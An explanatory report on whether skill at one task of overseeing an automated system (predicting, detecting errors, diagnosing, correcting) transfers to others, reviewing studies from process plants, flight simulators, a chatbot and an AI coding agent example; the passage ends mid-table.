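# Whether skill at one task of overseeing an automated system carries over to others

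## Oversight tasks and what it means for skill to carry over

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Operators of chemical plants and aircraft have done this for decades. People now oversee artificial intelligence too, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds when overseers have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, a remedy that is workable at that moment, and the skill to carry it out.

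An *oversight task* is any judgement a person makes about an automated system's behaviour, from predicting what it will do to taking over from it. Someone may be good at one oversight task and poor at another. How well skill at one task predicts skill at another matters to anyone who picks overseers, trains them or builds tools for them, since a test or course can cover only part of the job.

### A programmer checks an agent's code

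In an invented example, a programmer at a public library asks an AI coding agent (a program that plans, writes and runs code from a written request) for a function that calculates the fine for an overdue book. The first three days are free, each later day costs 20 pence, and the maximum fine is £5. The agent writes a function that charges nothing for the first three days, but once a book is later than that, it charges for those three days too, so a book four days late costs 80 pence instead of 20.

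| Oversight task | What it asks of a person | In the library case |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict what output the system will give for a stated input | Guess what code the agent will write from this request |
| Failure anticipation | Predict, before seeing the answer, whether the system will be right or wrong | Judge whether the agent will slip on a rule with free days in it |
| Error detection | Notice that an output or a behaviour is wrong | See that 80 pence is too much |
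| Diagnosis | Find the cause of the error | Trace the 80 pence to the line that multiplies by every day late |
| Correction | Put a right output in place of the wrong one, or bring the system back to its proper state | Subtract the three free days |
| Reliance decision | Choose whether to accept the output, override it or do the work oneself | Keep the code, change it or write the function by hand |

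Both kinds of prediction require knowledge of the agent's habits, but failure anticipation requires less detail. A programmer may expect trouble with anything that involves dates without knowing what the trouble will be. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use such agents, twelve of them at one large technology company. One developer described a sense of what the agent gets wrong and what it gets right almost every time, which helped in deciding how much guidance to give. Much of this work comes before the agent starts. The developers limited what it could touch, drafted plans with it and split large jobs into small ones that they could test separately.

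Detecting an error requires a standard to compare the output against. Suppose the library already has three automatic tests: a book returned on time, one two days late and one sixty days late. The faulty function passes all three, because the £5 ceiling hides the overcharge on the sixty-day book. Only a book between 4 and 27 days late reveals the fault. The error is therefore a *silent defect*, one that the available automatic checks do not reveal, and the programmer has to think of a case that reveals it herself. Some developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct, a shortcut that would miss this error.

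Diagnosis means reasoning backwards from the symptom through code that someone else wrote. One developer compared it to reading another person's handwriting; another spent a good deal of time understanding the agent's code just to change something like a font size. If the programmer asks the agent for a repair, she has to review the whole function again, since the agent may have altered other lines too. She can also correct without diagnosing, by throwing the function away and writing a new one, so not every task depends on the one before it. Even when the tasks do follow one another, people stop at different points. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that some programmers produce evidence of a silent defect without recognising it, and some recognise the defect without resolving it.

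The reliance decision depends instead on the stakes and on the programmer's *unaided performance*, meaning how well she would do the job without the agent. Several developers gave agents free rein on prototypes, where the stakes were low, while one read every line of code meant for a larger system. Even when the agent's function is mediocre, overriding it is a mistake if the programmer would write a worse one herself.

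### Bainbridge on monitoring, diagnosis and takeover

The argument that such tasks need different skills long predates coding agents. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, where automatic controls ran the process and a human operator stood by. Bainbridge argued that designers automated what they could and left the operator with the rest.

Taking over by hand needs manual control skill. An experienced operator moves a plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has been monitoring for a long time may have become inexperienced. Diagnosis needs cognitive skill. The operator must know how the process can behave, which people learn by acting on it and seeing the result, and must have an up-to-date picture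 of its state. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form that picture. Monitoring needs knowledge of correct behaviour, such as the path a variable should follow through a batch. It also needs sustained attention, which even a motivated person cannot keep up for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

Bainbridge argued that simple pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise some faults, but that this training does not prepare them to deal with unknown faults or choose corrective actions. In this report's terms, practice at detecting errors transfers poorly to diagnosing and correcting them.

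Bainbridge's five-page paper cites other people's experiments in a line or two each and reports no scores for the same people on two tasks. Even if two tasks need different skills, people who are good at one may still tend to be good at the other, as good readers tend to spell well. Bainbridge also described connections between tasks. Manual control builds up the knowledge of the process that operators need to generate new strategies in an emergency, and she reported a concern that the operators who monitored plants in her day were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would lack. If so, practice at controlling a plant helps a person to monitor it, even though practice at recognising faults does little to help a person repair them, so skill might carry over in one direction and not in the other.

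### Three questions about two tasks

One question is whether people who do well on task A also do well on task B. A researcher can answer it by testing the same people on both tasks and computing the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when those who score well on one also tend to score well on the other. An employer who uses A as a test to choose staff for B needs this number. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes two usual kinds of overseer: domain experts, who know the subject well enough to judge the output, and people with special training in detecting AI failures. Appointing a domain expert assumes that people who do the work well also check it well.

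A trainer wants to know whether practice on task A improves performance on task B. *Transfer of training* is the change in performance on one task caused by practice on another, and measuring it takes a comparison group without that practice. A high score at the end of a course does not show transfer. The US National Academies note in a chapter on the subject that people can do well in training and then find that what they learned is not enough where they have to apply it.

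A third question is whether an interface or explanation that improves performance on A also improves performance on B. Designers ask this because A is often a *proxy task*, an easily run test that stands in for the task that matters. Answering it means comparing designs rather than individual overseers.

These answers can differ, as a small invented example shows. Five programmers take two tests, one on predicting an agent's code and one on finding errors in it. They then practise predicting the code and retake the error-finding test.

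| Programmer | Predicting | Finding errors, before practice | Finding errors, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 52 | 62 |
| Ben | 50 | 44 | 54 |
| Carla | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Dev | 70 | 56 | 66 |
| Ewa | 80 | 68 | 78 |

Everyone gains 10 points from the practice. The correlation between predicting and finding errors is 0.78 both before and after, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the differences between people. It would also be 0.78 if the practice had added nothing. If the error scores were rearranged so that Ana had 56, Ben 52, Carla 68, Dev 44 and Ewa 60, the correlation would be zero, but practice could still raise each person's score by 10 points.

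Both mismatches have ordinary causes. Two scores can correlate because both depend on something the practice doesn't change, such as years of programming or a willingness to read slowly. Practice can help learners of all initial abilities equally by teaching them a single useful fact, such as that this agent mishandles free days.

Some of the 10-point gain may come from taking the error test twice. If five similar programmers who practised nothing also gained 4 points that way, the transfer effect of practice at predicting is 6 points.

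Suppose next that the agent explains its code in one of two styles. With style X, programmers predict 80 per cent of the agent's outputs and catch 50 per cent of its errors; with style Y, they predict 65 per cent and catch 60 per cent. A designer who tested only prediction would choose X, and programmers would catch fewer errors as a result. Within each style, the programmers who predict better might still catch more errors, so a strong correlation between the two skills across people would not prevent this mistake.

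*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its standard formulation. In the proxy task, people predict what an AI will decide about the fat content of a meal. In the actual task, they make that decision themselves with the AI's advice available. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the actual task. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this because predicting the AI's decision forces people to attend to the AI and its explanation, while people making their own decision can ignore both. The two tasks were used in separate experiments comparing styles of explanation, so the finding concerns how to test designs and does not show whether people who are good at predicting the AI's decisions also make good decisions themselves.

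### Measuring detection

The share of errors a person catches is a poor measure of error detection by itself, since someone who rejects everything catches them all. Researchers therefore count *hits*, the faulty items that a person flags, alongside *false alarms*, the sound items that the person flags as well. Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each item leaves the reviewer with an impression of how wrong it looks, that faulty items look worse on average, and that impressions vary from item to item. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the usual definition of sensitivity, written d′: the distance between the average impressions from the two kinds of item, in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero the reviewer cannot tell them apart. In practice

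d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The reviewer flags whatever looks worse than some threshold, the *criterion*, and a person can move that threshold without getting any better at telling good from bad.

Suppose two reviewers each examine 50 faulty and 50 sound functions. Farid flags 40 of the faulty ones and 20 of the sound ones, while Greta flags 30 and 10. Each is right about 70 of the 100 functions, and each has a d′ (a measure of how well they tell faulty functions from sound ones) of about 1.1. They differ only in their criterion, or how readily they flag a function, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual scores for accuracy and reliance don't reveal such a difference. This matters for claims of transfer because a course that merely made Greta more suspicious could turn her results into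 Farid's, raising her hit rate from 60 to 80 per cent without making her any better at telling faulty functions from sound ones. The two reviewers are equally accurate only because half the functions are faulty. If one in ten were, Farid would be right 62 per cent of the time and Greta 78 per cent.

The same model fits decisions about whether to rely on AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates a person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice from a general tendency to accept it. That tendency raises *team accuracy*, the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with a system's help, if the AI is more accurate than the person, but can lower it if the person is more accurate. Two people who spot errors equally well can therefore differ in team accuracy because one of them misjudges the system's accuracy or their own.

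### Measuring transfer, and the limits of short tests

For training experiments, Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for the US Air Force, set out a simple measure. Count the trials that an untrained control group needs to reach a fixed standard on task B, and the trials that a group with earlier practice on task A needs. Then

percentage transfer = (control group's trials − trained group's trials) / control group's trials × 100.

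If the control group takes 20 trials and the trained group 14, transfer is 30 per cent. A negative figure means the practice hindered learning. The percentage doesn't include the amount of practice, so Payne also gave a transfer effectiveness ratio, which divides the trials saved by the number of practice trials on A. If the trained group needed 12 practice trials to save 6, the ratio would be 0.5.

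For test scores, the guide reverses the subtraction, so an average flying grade of 10.50 against the control group's 8.75 counts as 20 per cent transfer. These percentages can mislead because they depend on the control group's score. A gain of 10 points is 20 per cent where the controls score 50 but 12.5 per cent where they score 80, even though the practice may have helped both groups equally. Payne also warned that studies that neglect details of method, such as a delay between practice and test, tend to be inconclusive. A loosely run experiment that finds no transfer is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

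Correlations have a weakness of their own. Every test score is partly luck, and a test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. A perfectly reliable test has a reliability of 1. Luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on another, so it dilutes whatever relation exists:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

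A true correlation of 0.6, measured with tests whose reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, appears as about 0.27. Even two tests of the same ability would correlate at only 0.45. Reliabilities this low can easily arise in oversight research, where a single realistic case can take many minutes, so each person may be given only a few. Dissanayake and colleagues could give each programmer only two silent defects, so a person's detection score could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Making both tests four times as long, with items of the same kind, would raise the observed correlation from 0.27 to about 0.46.

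Sampling error adds to this problem. With 40 participants, an observed correlation of 0.27 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.54, which includes both no relation and a fairly strong one. Unreliable tests are less of a problem in training experiments, because luck tends to cancel out in a group's average. A test too crude to rank individual programmers may therefore still show that practice helped them as a group. The unreliability makes a difference between two groups harder to detect, so more participants are needed, but it does not shrink the difference itself.

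## Laboratory experiments on controlling, monitoring and predicting a system

Bainbridge (1983) reported a concern that people who monitored plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work. Kessel and Wickens (1982) had already tested a small version of this idea in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*. Eighteen people either steered a symbol on a screen or watched an autopilot steer it, and both groups had to notice when the system began to respond differently. Those who steered noticed faster and more accurately. Their skill carried over when they later only watched, but practice at watching did not carry over to steering, a pattern called *asymmetric transfer*.

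### A tracking task with hidden changes

A target drifted around a small screen on a partly predictable path, and a person or an automated system had to keep a cursor on it. The cursor responded to a control stick and to a random disturbance. Normally the position of the stick mainly set the cursor's speed. Occasionally the computer introduced a failure by making the stick mainly set the cursor's acceleration instead. The cursor then kept gathering speed while the stick was off centre, so the person had to start braking well before it reached the target. People pressed a trigger when they noticed a failure. If they hadn't responded within six seconds, the system returned to normal. The computer introduced failures only when the cursor was near the target, because at other times the change could make the cursor jump visibly.

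Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, had already used the task with five student pilots. Each student steered on some trials and watched an autopilot on others, and the autopilot tracked about as accurately as the student. With no other work to do, the students caught on average about 69 per cent of failures when watching and just under half when steering. In six-second intervals without a failure, they raised false alarms about 14 per cent of the time when watching and 12 per cent when steering. But all five responded more slowly when watching.

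The five students in Wickens and Kessel's experiment noticed failures faster when they steered than when they watched, but they weren't better at telling a failure from normal running. Wickens and Kessel counted the faster detection as an advantage for steering, because a correct response can come too late to be useful and because the loss of accuracy was small on their measure, which allows for false alarms. They also acknowledged that going from steering to watching mostly shifted the balance from speed towards accuracy, since someone who waits longer sees more evidence.

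### What the eye sees and the hand feels

People who steer can use *proprioception*, the sense of what their own limbs are doing, as well as the screen, which is all that people who only watch have. But steering can also hide a failure. Once people adapt their movements to the new rule, the cursor returns to the target and the screen looks normal. The only remaining sign of the failure is then their unusual hand movements, and people tend to be less sensitive to what they feel than to what they see when the two conflict.

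Wickens and Kessel looked for both kinds of cue in recordings of the five students. After a failure, the error on the screen grew less when a student was steering than when the autopilot was, and the student's hand moved faster, as expected of someone adapting. Larger errors on the screen went with quicker detection in both modes. When students steered, faster hand movements also went with quicker detection, but only weakly (a partial correlation of −0.17). Detections accumulated rapidly for roughly the first second and then more slowly when students steered, but at a steady rate when they watched. Wickens and Kessel attributed the rapid start to the feel of the hand adapting.

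This evidence is indirect, since a student who moves the stick faster is also looking at the screen. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes a later and more direct test, in which Kessel and Wickens compared a stick that resisted the hand with one that moved freely. They expected people to detect fewer failures with the free-moving stick, but that did not happen. The result counts against the idea that controllers depend on feeling the force. It doesn't rule out all bodily cues, because people can still feel where their hand is on a free-moving stick.

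### Three groups and two sessions

The five students worked in both modes, so whatever they learned by steering could also have helped them to watch. Kessel and Wickens therefore kept the modes apart in the transfer experiment, described in their conference report *The Internal Model*. They put eighteen male students into three groups that each worked for six consecutive days.

| Group | Days 1 to 3 | Days 4 to 6 |
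|---|---|---|
| Steered first | Steer | Watch |
| Watched first | Watch | Steer |
| Watched throughout | Watch | Watch |

Participants trained on the first day of each three-day session. On each of the other two days, each person completed 15 trials of two and a half minutes, with about five failures per trial. Kessel and Wickens combined accuracy and speed into one score, which was ten times the area under the ROC curve minus the average response time in seconds. The ROC curve plots hits against false alarms as a person's criterion for reporting a failure changes. The area under it is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never errs. A person who guesses and takes five seconds to respond would therefore score 0, and a perfect, instant detector would score 10. The weighting of accuracy against speed is arbitrary, so a percentage transfer based on these scores would mean little.

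In the first session, people who steered did better than people who watched on both accuracy and speed. The gap in the combined score was about five times as wide as in 1977. People who watched did about as well as the five students had, so the gap widened because those who steered were better at detection. Kessel and Wickens suggested that the students who alternated between modes had learned to depend on the screen even while steering, and so made less use of what they could feel through their hands.

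Kessel and Wickens compared people who monitored a system after three days of controlling it with people who were monitoring it for the first time. The former controllers scored reliably higher. They had also had three more days with the equipment, so the experiment needed a group that monitored throughout. That group was no better at monitoring in the second session than in the first, so familiarity alone does not seem to explain the former controllers' advantage. Comparing the two groups directly in their second session would have given stronger evidence, because the difference between a reliable gain and an unreliable one can itself be due to chance.

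To test transfer from watching to steering, they compared people who steered after three days of watching with people who were steering for the first time. The former monitors did much better on the first day of testing, but the difference had gone by the second day and was not statistically reliable overall. With only six people in each group, that is weak evidence that there was no transfer. Practice at watching may well have given people a head start that the others made up after a day of steering. That would still be a practical asymmetry, but a milder one than the 1982 paper's summary implies by reporting no transfer.

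Even after practice at steering, people who switched to watching in the second session detected failures less well than people who steered in that session.

Kessel and Wickens measured failure detection throughout. They found that practice at watching the system did not help people notice failures while steering it. This result doesn't show whether former monitors steered well, which is the takeover skill that concerned Bainbridge.

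Kessel and Wickens proposed that steering gives people a better *internal model*, their expectation of how the system will respond to a given input. The former controllers cannot have been relying on the feel of the stick, since they no longer held it. People who steer know their own input and see the response, while people who watch have to guess whether the autopilot or the disturbance moved the cursor. The 1982 paper adds that people with manual experience used different perceptual cues when monitoring from people without it. One result in *The Internal Model* is consistent with this. When people also had to balance a second, unstable cursor with the other hand, those watching in the first session detected failures as well as they had without the extra task, but the detection performance of those watching in the second session fell about as much as that of people who steered. Some of the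 second-session watchers had never steered, however, so longer practice of either kind might have changed what people looked for.

### Flight simulators and the opposite result

Some studies of pilots found that people detect failures better when they monitor an autopilot than when they fly by hand. In a 1975 experiment by Ephrath, which Wickens and Kessel describe, people made simulated landings in which they flew some axes of the aircraft's movement and the autopilot flew others. They missed fewer failures, and caught them sooner, on an axis that the autopilot was flying. In a 1977 follow-up by Ephrath and Curry, 15 professional pilots landed a simulator without being able to see the ground. According to Gawron, these pilots missed failures only on an axis they were flying by hand.

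Ephrath attributed the 1975 result to workload. Flying a landing by hand takes attention that the pilot could otherwise give to detecting failures, whereas a person following one cursor on one small screen is already looking where a failure will show. But workload doesn't account for everything. When Wickens and Kessel gave their five students a second task, detection became worse in both modes and the difference between the modes stayed about the same. In a 1977 conference paper, with only three people, Wickens and Kessel had found that the advantage of steering grew as the load increased. Gawron also describes an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people already had two other tasks to do by hand. They caught 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they also did the engine task manually, and less than 40 per cent when they monitored an automated version of it.

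The type of failure differed too. Ephrath's failures slowly pushed the aircraft off its path. A pilot corrects that with the usual control movements, so the controls feel much the same. In the tracking task, the system itself changed, and people had to move the stick differently to keep control. Ephrath's monitors could see the deviation on the display because the autopilot did not adapt to the failure. In an experiment Young published in 1969, monitors watched a display that another person was controlling. That person adapted, which reduced the visible error, and monitors took two to five times as long as controllers to notice the change.

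Rouse, whom Gawron quotes, suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps people detect a failure if it supplies cues that reveal the failure and the workload leaves them free to use those cues. The results of *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, by van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), fit this suggestion well. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft and faced two problems that developed gradually, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. One problem was a failing engine, which showed on a gauge. Pilots took an average of 20.8 seconds to notice it when flying by hand and 20.4 seconds on autopilot. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 noticed it from the gauge, while 13 noticed it from the aircraft's movement when flying by hand.

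The other problem was ice on the aircraft, which no instrument displayed. Pilots noticed it after 69.8 seconds when flying by hand and 77.7 seconds on autopilot, a difference just short of statistical significance. Eight pilots on autopilot noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting for the ice without realising it, which is how Wickens and Kessel had expected steering to hide a failure. On autopilot, pilots who kept their hands on the control column, which moved with the autopilot's commands, noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average than the rest. This may be partly because more watchful pilots keep their hands there. All the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but only six named icing as the plausible cause.

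### Learning by predicting and learning by controlling

In all these experiments, people were looking for failures. Psychologists have separately studied what people learn about a system that is working normally, and whether they learn it better by acting on the system or by predicting its behavior. In an invented example, three dials on a heater together determine the temperature of a room. A controller turns the dials to reach a target temperature. A predictor sees the dials change and says what the temperature will be, which is forward simulation.

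Osman and Speekenbrink (2012), in *Prediction and Control in a Dynamic Environment*, tested people who had learned a stable or unstable system either by controlling it or by predicting its outcome. In their first study, with 60 people, predictors controlled the system as well as controllers did once they had a short time to get used to it. In the second, with 28 people, controllers knew as much as predictors about how the settings related to the outcome. Controllers had an advantage overall, but both groups did well, and Osman and Speekenbrink concluded that what people learned was flexible enough to transfer in both directions. *Dynamics of decision-making*, an editorial on a collection that includes the paper, describes the transfer as going only from control to prediction, which is closer to Kessel and Wickens's result than to what Osman and Speekenbrink reported.

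*Prediction vs. Control*, an earlier conference abstract by Osman and Speekenbrink (2009), was less favourable to learning by control. Each predictor learned from the settings a controller had chosen, so both saw the same patterns. Learning by control brought only limited gains in later control, and in one of the two experiments predictors knew more than controllers about how the settings related to the outcome.

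The matched patterns may matter for the comparison with Kessel and Wickens. The predictors could see each setting and its outcome, including settings that a controller had chosen, but people who watched the autopilot could not see its stick movements. Part of the asymmetry in the tracking experiment may therefore have arisen because monitors could not see the autopilot's inputs, and a display that showed them might have reduced it. None of these experiments tested that directly.

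### Controlling a system and answering questions about it

Berry and Broadbent (1984) had reported a sharper split, in which people learned to control a simulated system well but answered questions about it badly. According to Tikhonov and DeDeo (2023), in *Prediction, Explanation, and Control*, Berry and Broadbent's work showed that the split depended on how obvious the system's rule was. People predicted the system as well as they controlled it when the rule was obvious, but when it was less obvious they struggled to predict the system even though they could still control it. Many psychologists took such results to mean that control rests mainly on *procedural knowledge*, which is knowing how to do something without being able to say how it works.

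Later researchers challenged that interpretation. Hagmayer and colleagues, whose work Tikhonov and DeDeo cite, found that people learned about causes spontaneously while trying to control a system. Holt and Osman (2017), in *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control*, compared several explanations of how people manage such tasks, including remembering what worked in similar situations, following rules of thumb and learning what causes what. Each explained some aspects of control well. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* cites evidence that people with a narrow goal in a new environment learn less about its overall structure. Someone who has learned only how to keep a system at one target may therefore answer general questions badly because they never explored the rest of the system, not because their knowledge can't be put into words.

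Tikhonov and DeDeo tested three skills on one system, a simple chatbot that replied to a person's emoji with one of four emojis. Its reply depended on its last message and on which of two emojis the person sent. Most replies were fully predictable in the easy version, and more were left to chance in the hard version. After 45 exchanges, each person answered one kind of question. Some predicted the next reply, some chose the message most likely to produce a given reply (control), and some said which of two earlier messages had caused a reply (explanation, which resembles diagnosis). The percentages of correct answers below are for people who could see the whole exchange, and answers were judged against what each person had seen the chatbot do. Guessing would give 50%.

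| Version | Prediction | Explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 74 | 61 | 79 |
| Hard | 49 | 54 | 69 |

In the hard version, people could control the chatbot, but others with the same experience did no better than chance at predicting it. This matched the pattern Berry and Broadbent had described. Tikhonov and DeDeo warned that the practice phase favoured control, because people had spent it choosing messages and seeing the replies.

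In a further experiment, 240 people did all three tasks. If one mental model of the chatbot supports all three, people who do well on one task should do well on the others. The correlations were weak and appeared only for the easy version, mostly between prediction and control. But each person answered only five questions of each type, and such short tests weaken the measured correlations. Tikhonov and DeDeo calculated that if some people had a good model and got 70 per cent right on both prediction and control, while everyone else guessed, the expected correlation between the scores would be only about 0.17. The weak correlations are therefore compatible with either a shared model or separate skills.

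The last experiment trained each of 210 people to control, predict or explain the chatbot, with feedback, until they reached 65 per cent correct, and then tested them on the other two tasks without feedback. People who learned to control the chatbot could also predict and explain it. People who learned to predict it could also control it, and perhaps explain it. (According to the paper's abstract, prediction training did not transfer, but according to its results section, it did transfer to control.) People who learned to explain it managed the other tasks only when the whole exchange was visible. In the previous experiment, people asked for a cause picked the more recent message 64 per cent of the time, which could produce some right answers without much understanding of the chatbot.

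This resembles Kessel and Wickens's asymmetry, in a task with no control stick to feel and no failure to detect. However, Tikhonov and DeDeo compared people's answers with chance rather than with an untrained group's answers, which weakens the evidence of transfer. Some of what people knew may have come from the 16 free exchanges everyone had with the chatbot before training. Tikhonov and DeDeo also excluded another 25 people who failed to reach 65 per cent, of whom 16 were learning to explain, eight to predict and one to control. These exclusions should have favoured explanation training by removing its weakest learners, but it still transferred least.

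## Simulated plants, where operators find faults and correct them

Tikhonov and DeDeo compared explaining a chatbot with controlling it, but their chatbot never broke down. When an alarm sounds in a process plant, the operator has to find the fault and return the plant to its proper state. Simulated plants let researchers score these two tasks separately.

*Process* (Jelsma and Bijlstra, 1990) describes a simulated distillery in which the same alarm can call for different corrections. Six automatic controllers hold the flows, levels and temperature at set values. If the flow out of the bottom of the column is too high because the controller has failed, the operator can switch to manual and set the valve herself. If it is too high because the valve is stuck, switching to manual does nothing, and she has to send a repair crew and manage without that valve until they finish. An operator who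 mistakes a stuck valve for a failed controller wastes time on a control that has no effect, so diagnosis helps correction here. But she can know that the valve is stuck without knowing how to keep the rest of the column steady during the repair.

### A picture of the plant and an account of how it works

Landeweerd (1979), in *Internal representation of a process, fault diagnosis and fault correction*, tested 87 trainee process operators on finding and correcting faults in a simulated process. Landeweerd also measured their visual "mental image" of the plant's structure (which parts it has and how they connect) and their verbal "mental model" of how the plant functions (what causes what).

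The usual account of the results is that trainees with a better mental image were better at diagnosing faults, and those with a better mental model were better at correcting them. This makes sense if diagnosis means tracing a symptom back through the plant's connections and correction means working out what an action will do.

With 87 people, a significant link can be weak, since a correlation of only 0.21 is statistically significant but accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences in performance. The same trainees may have done well at both jobs because those who could picture the plant tended to understand how it works. The results don't show whether teaching someone the layout would improve their diagnosis.

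### Teaching people to find new faults

Most training experiments in simulated plants test only whether people can handle new faults. Such an experiment might test whether an operator's skill at diagnosing leaks carries over to a blockage, which she has never practised finding. It would not test whether practice at finding leaks also makes her better at keeping the column steady during a repair, which is a different oversight task.

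New faults are harder partly because people often diagnose old ones without much reasoning. Bainbridge (1998), in *Processes underlying human performance*, explains that an operator can recognise a frequent fault from its pattern on the display if no other fault produces that pattern. Other faults may require reasoning from how the equipment is built and what its parts do. Experienced people also consider few explanations. In an experiment by Amalberti that Bainbridge describes, pilots diagnosing aircraft faults gave only one or two explanations in 80 per cent of their responses. Considering so few is fast, but it works badly if the real cause isn't among them.

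Trainers disagreed about whether people need to understand a plant to diagnose new faults. Shepherd and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of plant failures from a control panel*, compared three training methods. One group only practised naming faults from the panel, another also learned how the plant worked, and a third learned rules for diagnosis. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, cite this experiment and an earlier one by Crossman and Cooke as evidence that people who learn procedures do at least as well as people who learn the principles of the system. According to their summary, this held for new faults as well as familiar ones.

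Patrick and Haines (1988), in *Training and transfer of fault-finding skill*, got a different result. As Sauer and colleagues describe it, one group learned rules of thumb for diagnosis and another heard a "technical story" about what the system's components did. The groups did equally well on familiar faults, but the group that learned rules did worse on new ones.

The two results may conflict because "rules" can mean different things. A rule such as "if the pressure is low and the temperature is high, suspect the pump" covers only the faults its author had in mind. A rule such as "find the first point in the line where something is wrong" also works for faults nobody has listed. A course teaching the first kind would be close to practice at recognising patterns, whereas the second kind amounts to a general search strategy.

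### What a search strategy saves

In an invented example, a factory pipes water to a vat through eight parts in a row, numbered from 1 at the source to 8 at the vat. One part is leaking oil into the water, and each is equally likely to be the cause. The operator can take a sample between any two parts, which will be oily if the leak is upstream and clean if it is downstream. A second vat, fed from the line just after part 4, has clean water.

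| Way of searching | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Work back from the vat, one part at a time | 1 to 7, about 4.4 on average |
| Sample the middle of the remaining parts each time | 3 |
| Rule out parts 1 to 4 because the second vat is clean, then sample the middle | 2 |

Say the leak is in part 6. The second vat is clean, so the leak could be in any of parts 5 to 8. A sample taken between parts 6 and 7 is oily, so the leak is in part 5 or 6. A sample taken between parts 5 and 6 is clean, so it must be in part 6. The operator can work this out from how the parts connect, without knowing what any of them does.

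The advantage of halving grows with the size of the system. Finding a fault in a line of 64 parts takes six samples by halving, but can take 63 by working back one part at a time. In a 1978 study of fault-finding in networks shown on a screen, however, Rouse found that people fell further short of the best possible search as the networks grew. When the problems came at a forced pace, people resorted to brute force. They made substantially fewer mistaken diagnoses when a computer did the bookkeeping for them.

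The operator needs to know the factory if the second vat has an oil filter on its branch. The vat's water would then be clean even if part 2 were leaking, so she would be wrong to rule out the first four parts. Someone who knows the factory may also know that part 7 has a seal that often fails, and start there. After finding the leak, she still has to decide whether she can shut off the water without spoiling what is in the vat, and the search strategy doesn't help with that.

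### From abstract networks to particular systems

Researchers built two simulations, TASK and FAULT, to train and study this kind of search. TASK presents randomly generated networks that represent no particular equipment, and the person has to find the faulty element as quickly as possible. FAULT presents a network that represents a specific system. If people learn a general way of searching on TASK, they should be able to use it on FAULT.

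Hunt (1981), in *Human Pattern Recognition and Information Seeking in Simulated Fault Diagnosis Tasks*, tested this with 34 people, who solved an average of 160 problems each over ten weeks. Computer help with the abstract networks reduced the errors that people made on FAULT, so something they learned with that help carried over. But the finding doesn't show how much practice on the networks would reduce errors without the help. The transfer was also from one diagnosis task to another, in a different system.

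Hunt also wrote a computer model of how people searched. Some of the model's rules recognised patterns of symptoms, while others used the connections between parts to decide where to look next. The model chose exactly the same action as the person half the time and used the same rule about 70 per cent of the time. Rules about connections are more likely to carry over, since a pattern of symptoms in one system may mean nothing in another. This is an inference from the kinds of rule, which the percentages don't test.

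A third simulation, PLANT, covered more of the operator's job. People supervised the flow of fluid through tanks joined by valves and tried to keep production high as parts failed, so they had to detect, diagnose and compensate for faults. Jelsma and Bijlstra concluded from research with all three simulations that traditional courses taught too much theory, and that operators would do better to learn procedures for managing faults. Only the PLANT research can support this recommendation for correcting faults, because in TASK and FAULT people only had to find the faulty part. Jelsma and Bijlstra also warned that results from such simplified systems may be less valid for real plants.

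### Procedures against understanding in a simulated spacecraft

Later experiments used a more elaborate simulation called the Cabin Air Management System, or CAMS. It simulates a spacecraft's life support because the European Space Agency funded the work. Automatic controllers regulate oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity. The operator watches them, diagnoses any fault, orders a repair and takes manual control if necessary. The five variables affect one another, so a clumsy correction to one can disturb the others.

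Sauer and colleagues gave 25 people, mostly engineers and chemists, about six hours of training. Thirteen learned set procedures for identifying and managing faults, and the instructor declined to explain how the subsystems interacted. The other twelve learned how the system worked. Their instructor kept asking them to predict what a fault would do and then explain what had happened, and challenged them when they were wrong. In effect, the second course used practice at forward simulation to teach diagnosis and correction.

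The test included practised faults, new faults of a similar type, and control panel failures. In a panel failure, the operator could neither repair the fault nor adjust the affected variable directly. If the cooler and the temperature panel failed together, for example, the operator could cool the cabin by letting in liquid nitrogen. Sauer and colleagues expected procedures to work better for practised faults and understanding to work better for the others. The analysis covers only the seventeen people who returned for a second test eight months later. The table shows the percentage of time the variables were outside safe limits.

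| Fault | Understanding, first test | Procedures, first test | Understanding, 8 months later | Procedures, 8 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
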